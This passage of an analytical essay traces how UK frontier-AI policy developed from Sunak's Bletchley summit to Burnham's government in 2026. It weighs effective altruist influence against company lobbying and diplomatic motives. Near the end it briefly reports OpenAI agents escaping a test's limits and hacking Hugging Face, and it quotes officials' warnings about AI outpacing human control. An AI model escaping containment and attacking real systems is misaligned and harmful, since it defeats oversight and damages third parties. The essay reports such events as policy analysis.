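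The alarming headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the first and third experiments. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which participants considered more likely than existential ones whatever they had read. In the second experiment, the headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points out of ten, which fell just short of statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The third experiment did not reproduce this result, but only the second included British participants, who made up half its sample, so a small effect specific to Britain remains possible.

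These results are good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed supply of worry about AI. Governments are different because they have a limited number of officials and limited parliamentary time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, likewise describes the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

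In Britain the evidence on that question is mixed. The Taskforce's money moved from public services towards frontier safety, and the AI Council closed. But the March white paper had already ruled out a new regulator and immediate legislation, when ministers were talking mainly about growth. Critics who wanted firmer action on bias or workplace surveillance had lost that argument before extinction became a theme of Sunak's speeches.

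### Benefits to large companies

On the summit's opening day, The Next Web (2023), a technology news site, quoted people from the start-up world who felt excluded. One complained that the 100 guests were mainly world leaders and big technology companies, while the smaller firms and open-source developers who often pioneer new ideas were not heard. Ekaterina Almasque, a partner at the venture capital firm OpenOcean, called the focus on big tech disappointing. Start-up investors and the companies that attended both had an interest in who writes the rules.

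Loi and colleagues explain why large AI companies might prefer to discuss extinction. Their profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. Neither outcome costs a company anything this year, whereas enforcing the law on discrimination or data protection might. The AI Now Institute adds that concern about extreme risks brought governments closer to the industry. Most of the resulting measures were voluntary, and the British and American safety institutes developed many of their testing standards with companies such as Anthropic and Scale AI.

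The same AI Now report contains the best evidence against a simple version of this charge. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed documentation and review requirements on the largest developers of the most advanced models. Large parts of the industry fought it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told Congress that regulation was essential, but fifteen months later the company was lobbying against what AI Now considers a minor safety measure. Anthropic first opposed the bill, then said its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". The governor vetoed the bill.

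Large companies have opposed rules based on warnings about extreme risk, which would be strange if the warnings were mainly a way for them to get favourable rules. A better explanation is that companies gain from such warnings while the measures stay voluntary, and turn against the warnings when a legislature proposes binding measures. Britain's 2023 arrangement suited the companies, which promised access to their models but had no legal duty to provide it.

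Large companies have also used the distraction argument. Swoboda and colleagues cite Nick Clegg, Britain's former deputy prime minister, who as Meta's president of global affairs said that AI's current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Meta would have had much to lose from strict rules on frontier models. Clegg and the executives who signed the extinction statement may have been sincere, and a company's interest in an argument doesn't determine whether it is correct.

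### Unaccountable influence

Spiked, a British online magazine hostile to what it sees as elite opinion, published the bluntest charge of capture. Orlowski (2023) wrote that "the weirdos have captured Westminster" in *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI?*, which does not mention Clarke's article. Orlowski pointed out that the government's 62-page AI strategy of 2021 had covered existential risk in three paragraphs on the last page. Two years later, existential risk was the subject of a global summit. Orlowski attributed the change to "tech-bro advisers" and about $500m from effective altruists, and quoted an anonymous Whitehall insider who said that questioning the new consensus could end a career.

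The contrast with 2021 is striking, but ChatGPT came out in between, and Orlowski doesn't separate its effect from that of the money. The article also relied on doubt about whether AI had made much progress, which has since become harder to defend. The insider's claim would be more serious if true, because officials who are afraid to disagree can't correct a minister's mistakes, but it has only one unnamed source.

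Loi and colleagues give a more specific example from the United States. A fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed Max Katz in Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. A foundation with a particular view of AI's risks therefore had a connection to a senior lawmaker's adviser, and voters had no say in it. The example shows access, but Loi and colleagues don't identify a decision that Heinrich made differently as a result.

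The objection is strongest when it doesn't depend on whether effective altruists are right about AI. A few donors can pay for research, train people for government and fund the organisations that advise it, and the public can't remove them if the advice turns out badly. Herbert, from inside the movement, made much the same point when he questioned guiding society without wider participation. Conflict-of-interest rules don't address this objection because they deal with private gain.

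Defenders can reply that charities, unions and companies also try to influence ministers without standing for election, and that ministers remain answerable for their decisions. They can also point to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, in which 59% of an American sample agreed with the 2023 extinction statement and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities also runs the effective altruism movement's own survey, but Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) found that 67% of 1,509 American adults favoured a more demanding proposal, a temporary pause on AI that can outperform people at most tasks until stronger regulations were in place.

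Those figures suggest that concern about advanced AI is not confined to a small group. But the respondents were American, and they were not asked in either poll who should advise a government or attend its summits. The Citizens, the non-profit behind the Byline Times investigation, held a "People's Summit for AI Safety" on 30 October 2023, two days before Sunak's summit. The actor and filmmaker Alex Winter, who took part, wanted experts and activists to explain the issues openly so that ordinary citizens could "play a role in their future".

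## What the government did next

### The Bletchley summit

Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Ministers limited the agenda mostly to frontier AI. On the first day, four separate sessions discussed different kinds of risk: misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, loss of human control, and the effects of building frontier AI into everyday life, such as bias and disrupted elections. Only the last session covered the harms that critics accused Sunak of neglecting. On the second day, Sunak met a smaller group of governments, companies and experts.

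The guests included Kamala Harris, the president of the European Commission, a Chinese vice-minister, Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The published list of participating organisations included Open Philanthropy (EA's largest funder), the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. It also included two of EA's sharpest critics, the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. The government had settled the agenda before these groups arrived, so their attendance does not show that they shaped it.

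Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether intentional or not. It also mentioned fairness, privacy and bias, but did not use the word "extinction". The signatories promised to study the risks together and develop their own policies, without taking on any binding obligations. The United States and China both signed, which is hard to attribute to a circle of advisers in London, although such vague commitments were easy to sign.

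Two other results had more practical effect. A group of governments, not including China, and the leading AI companies agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release. Sunak also announced that Yoshua Bengio would lead an international scientific report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI.

The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (AISI), with Hogarth still its chair. Its job was to test advanced models, do basic safety research and share what it learned, and it had no power to regulate. Its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, covers disinformation, cyberattacks, chemical weapons and chatbots that give biased advice. It attributes the fear that humanity could lose control of advanced systems to "some experts", but states as the government's own view that the ability to develop powerful systems "outpaces our ability to make them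 safe".

### Sunak's refusal to legislate early

Sunak chose not to propose a law on AI, despite his government's fear of losing control of the technology. In a speech on 26 October 2023, a week before the summit, he said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He also said that AI companies should not be "marking their own homework". The government planned to learn how to test the companies' models before considering legislation.

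The King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws for the year, came five days after the summit and contained no general AI bill. In February 2024 ministers conceded that every country would eventually have to legislate on AI, once it understood the risks better, but they set no date. Sunak left office that July without introducing a general AI bill.

This limits how much influence people worried about extinction could have had. The Future of Life Institute had asked for a six-month pause on training the largest models, but the government held a conference and set up a laboratory instead. Not everyone in AI safety wanted an early law, though. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience had been pleased with the March 2023 white paper, and one could reasonably argue that rules would be useless until researchers had worked out how to test for the dangers. Sunak's policy was close to what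 people with that view would have asked for.

### Competing explanations for the turn

Advice from people with EA links explains the work of the Taskforce and then AISI better than it explains the government's other actions. Staff and partners from groups such as Redwood Research and ARC Evals brought methods for testing dangerous capabilities and an interest in loss of control, and the technology department had little of either in early 2023. But most of them arrived too late to explain Sunak's change of language or the summit, and the official papers don't connect Clifford and Rajkumar, who arrived earlier, with EA. Nor does such advice explain the refusal to legislate, which continued the white paper's policy.

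The timing fits much better with influence from the company leaders. Sunak announced the summit about two weeks after he met them in May 2023, and by Ritchie and colleagues' account they had suggested it to him. Their involvement also fits the voluntary testing agreement, which gave the government access to models while leaving the companies free to withdraw it. Ministers had ruled out immediate legislation two months before the meeting, so it is harder to credit the leaders with the absence of a law. The companies also had no obvious need for a public laboratory that might publish embarrassing findings about their products, even if some of them welcomed it.

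Sunak used scientists' warnings as his public justification. He cited AI's pioneers in June, and in October he repeated the extinction statement that Hinton and Bengio had signed. The choice of Bengio to lead the international report follows naturally from taking such warnings seriously. But in October both men also signed a paper calling for governments to enforce safety standards, and Sunak did not take that advice. The scientists' authority explains why a prime minister could talk about extinction without sounding eccentric, but it explains much less of what he then did.

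Concern among security officials would explain the attention to cyberattacks and biological weapons, and why the Taskforce's board included security officials. In October the government also took the unusual step of publishing an assessment of AI's risks that drew on the intelligence agencies. This explanation is hard to check because what officials told Sunak that spring is not public. It also fits badly with his decision to invite China, which his predecessor Liz Truss asked him to reverse.

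Sunak also wanted a diplomatic role. Britain had left the EU and had no vote on the AI law that Brussels was finishing, and the leading companies were mostly American. No other government had yet claimed the lead on frontier safety. Sunak's diplomatic ambition explains the summit, the invitation to China, and a declaration mild enough for both Washington and Beijing to sign. In *Business Appointment Application* (2025), a letter about Sunak's later work at Anthropic, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) called him "the driving force" behind the summit. But this ambition does not explain why he also funded a research team, which he did not need to host a summit.

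The EA explanation therefore works better for decisions made further from the prime minister. It accounts well for researchers' choice of tests, but poorly for the summit and the decision about whether to pass a law. Sunak's own ambitions and the influence of company leaders explain the summit more directly. The record doesn't show what Clifford and other advisers told Sunak between April and early June 2023, and a frank account of those conversations could change this ranking of explanations.

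### Labour keeps the institute and turns to growth

Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. That month, Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, asked Matt Clifford to write a plan for making the most of AI's opportunities. The AI Opportunities Action Plan came out in January 2025 with 50 recommendations, mostly on data centres, public data, skills and the use of AI in public services. It also recommended continued support for AISI. Clifford then became Keir Starmer's adviser on AI opportunities.

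Clifford had prepared a Conservative summit about catastrophic risk and, within a year, was writing a Labour plan for economic growth. It seems likelier that ministers of both parties wanted a well-connected technology investor, and chose for themselves what to ask about, than that Clifford's influence outlasted the government that first brought it in. Labour chose the plan's subject, and Clifford had already made a commercial case for AI safety under Sunak. Either way, someone whose main purpose was to frighten ministers about AI would have been an odd choice to write the plan.

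In February 2025 Kyle renamed AISI the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. AISI's founding document had included biased advice among the harms, so the change gave critics in AI ethics stronger grounds for complaint than they had under Sunak. The government may have acted for diplomatic reasons. In the same week, Britain had joined the United States in declining to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, and the new Trump administration disliked both "safety" as a slogan and attempts to police bias.

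The government remained concerned about loss of control after the change. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, a letter to Parliament, Kyle wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report to support this and to justify keeping the subject on the institute's agenda. Sunak, who belonged to a different party, had asked Bengio at Bletchley to lead that report.

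### Sunak's job at Anthropic

In September 2025 ACOBA, which advised former ministers on the jobs they took after leaving office, wrote to Sunak about a paid, part-time post as a senior adviser to Anthropic. He described the job as like working in an internal think tank, advising the company's leaders on geopolitics and the world economy. His pay would go to the Richmond Project, a charity he and his wife had set up.

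ACOBA attached conditions that ran for two years from his last day as a minister, in July 2024. He could not lobby the British government for Anthropic, use his contacts to help it, advise it on government contracts or initiate dealings with the government on its behalf. He could advise only on strategy, economics and geopolitics, and had to avoid matters that conflicted with his time in office. He took the job more than a year into the two years, and these conditions lapsed in July 2026. A further ban on using privileged information had no time limit.

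The committee decided nobody could reasonably see the post as a reward. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision Sunak had made that was specific to Anthropic, and the company's agreements with the government came after he left office. Sunak said he had never had a one-to-one meeting with Anthropic as prime minister. He had met its chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the May 2023 roundtable. The committee acknowledged that Sunak had introduced policies "that could be seen as beneficial" to a company such as Anthropic.

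These findings concern favours, which the rules are meant to deal with. They don't settle whether Amodei and the other two company heads changed Sunak's mind at that roundtable, which can happen in one meeting. Like Clifford's later job at the same company, the appointment is weak evidence about what happened in 2023. It does show that Sunak and a company known for its warnings about AI got on well enough to work together two years later.

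### AISI in 2026

Jade Leung, who joined the Taskforce's research team from OpenAI in 2023, rose further in government than anyone else on that team's first published list. By September 2026 she was the prime minister's adviser on AI and AISI's chief technology officer. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced on 23 September that she would leave both full-time posts at the end of the month because of personal circumstances. She would become vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the AI Taskforce (a newer body than the one Hogarth chaired), and take a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

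The announcement credits Leung with a leading role in establishing AISI, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, also thanked her for an AI deal with Ukraine and for "AI Growth Zones" across Britain. The announcement does not connect her with effective altruism. Her career is good evidence that a researcher recruited in 2023 still had influence with the prime minister three years later. By then her brief included economic growth, so not everything she advised on was an AI safety project.

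AISI still depended on companies' goodwill. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On 4 September the science committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She also asked what duty companies had to report such incidents, and how confident ministers were in the tests that developers ran before releasing a model.

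The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, went further. The committee, whose members come from three parties, identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of any statutory power to get access to models, mandatory incident reporting, independent checks on companies' safety claims and a "power to stop". Three years after Bletchley, AISI could examine a model only if its developer agreed, and the government still had no general means of making the developer act on AISI's findings.

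On 29 November AISI's directors sent a warning to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July. Henry de Zoete, who had advised Sunak on AI in 2023, and Nate Burnikell signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Burnham read parts of the letter to the Commons Liaison Committee the next day, and committee member Liam Byrne published a transcript. According to Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was speeding up development. They believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

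Press reports made the letter sound slightly more certain than that. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, says AISI judged that AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In Byrne's transcript, those words are Burnham's own comment, made after he finished quoting the letter. In the passage he had just read, the directors called it "highly uncertain" how far the process would go. They were blunter about existing safety techniques. According to the same Reuters story, they said these had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems.

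Faisal's *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (2026), on the technology site Paktechstan, quotes a still stronger line from the letter, in which the directors say there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. Faisal's figures for AI's growing part in AI research come from the companies. Anthropic, for example, reported that AI led 26% of its research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. A government has to rely partly on what the companies choose to publish to judge how close AI is to building its own successors. Byrne complained to Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how it used AI to keep AI safe.

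Burnham responded with four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent verification, and AI that serves the public good. He suggested that independent experts might work in the companies' laboratories. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) set out his plans for a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency and a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. The latest Budget had allocated another £500m to testing frontier AI and defending public services against cyberattacks. But Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation. Like Sunak, he started with an international meeting, a public laboratory and the companies' consent.

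### Whether the policy's survival counts against Clarke

Labour kept AISI, and Burnham called it "a global asset" and gave Sunak credit for it. Labour had its own advisers and owed nothing to Sunak, the Conservative prime minister who had championed frontier AI safety. If he had taken up the subject only because a few people influenced him, Labour could easily have dropped it.

Labour ministers also had reasons that Sunak lacked. By late 2026 AI agents had broken out of a test and attacked a real company. Burnham told the Liaison Committee that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. A minister could reach Burnham's position from those facts without any contact with effective altruists. MPs from several parties also pressed for tougher rules, so it would be hard to attribute the pressure to a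 small group.

The same history is also consistent with lasting influence. People who help to found an institution don't have to persuade each new prime minister themselves, because its staff will brief whoever holds the office. Leung, Clifford and de Zoete all worked on AI for governments of both parties. When Byrne asked Burnham about his dealings with the AI companies, Burnham said that his intervention had come from conversations with them and with other leaders, and "from the AI Security Institute". Two days earlier, he had spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Sunak had also met both men in May 2023, before changing his emphasis.

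This continuity is better evidence of the policy's usefulness to later governments than of who started it. If effective altruists were right about the danger, Labour would have kept the policy on its merits whether the movement's influence in 2023 had been decisive or marginal. Sunak's briefing papers from April to June 2023 would be far better evidence of his motives than anything Burnham did three years later.
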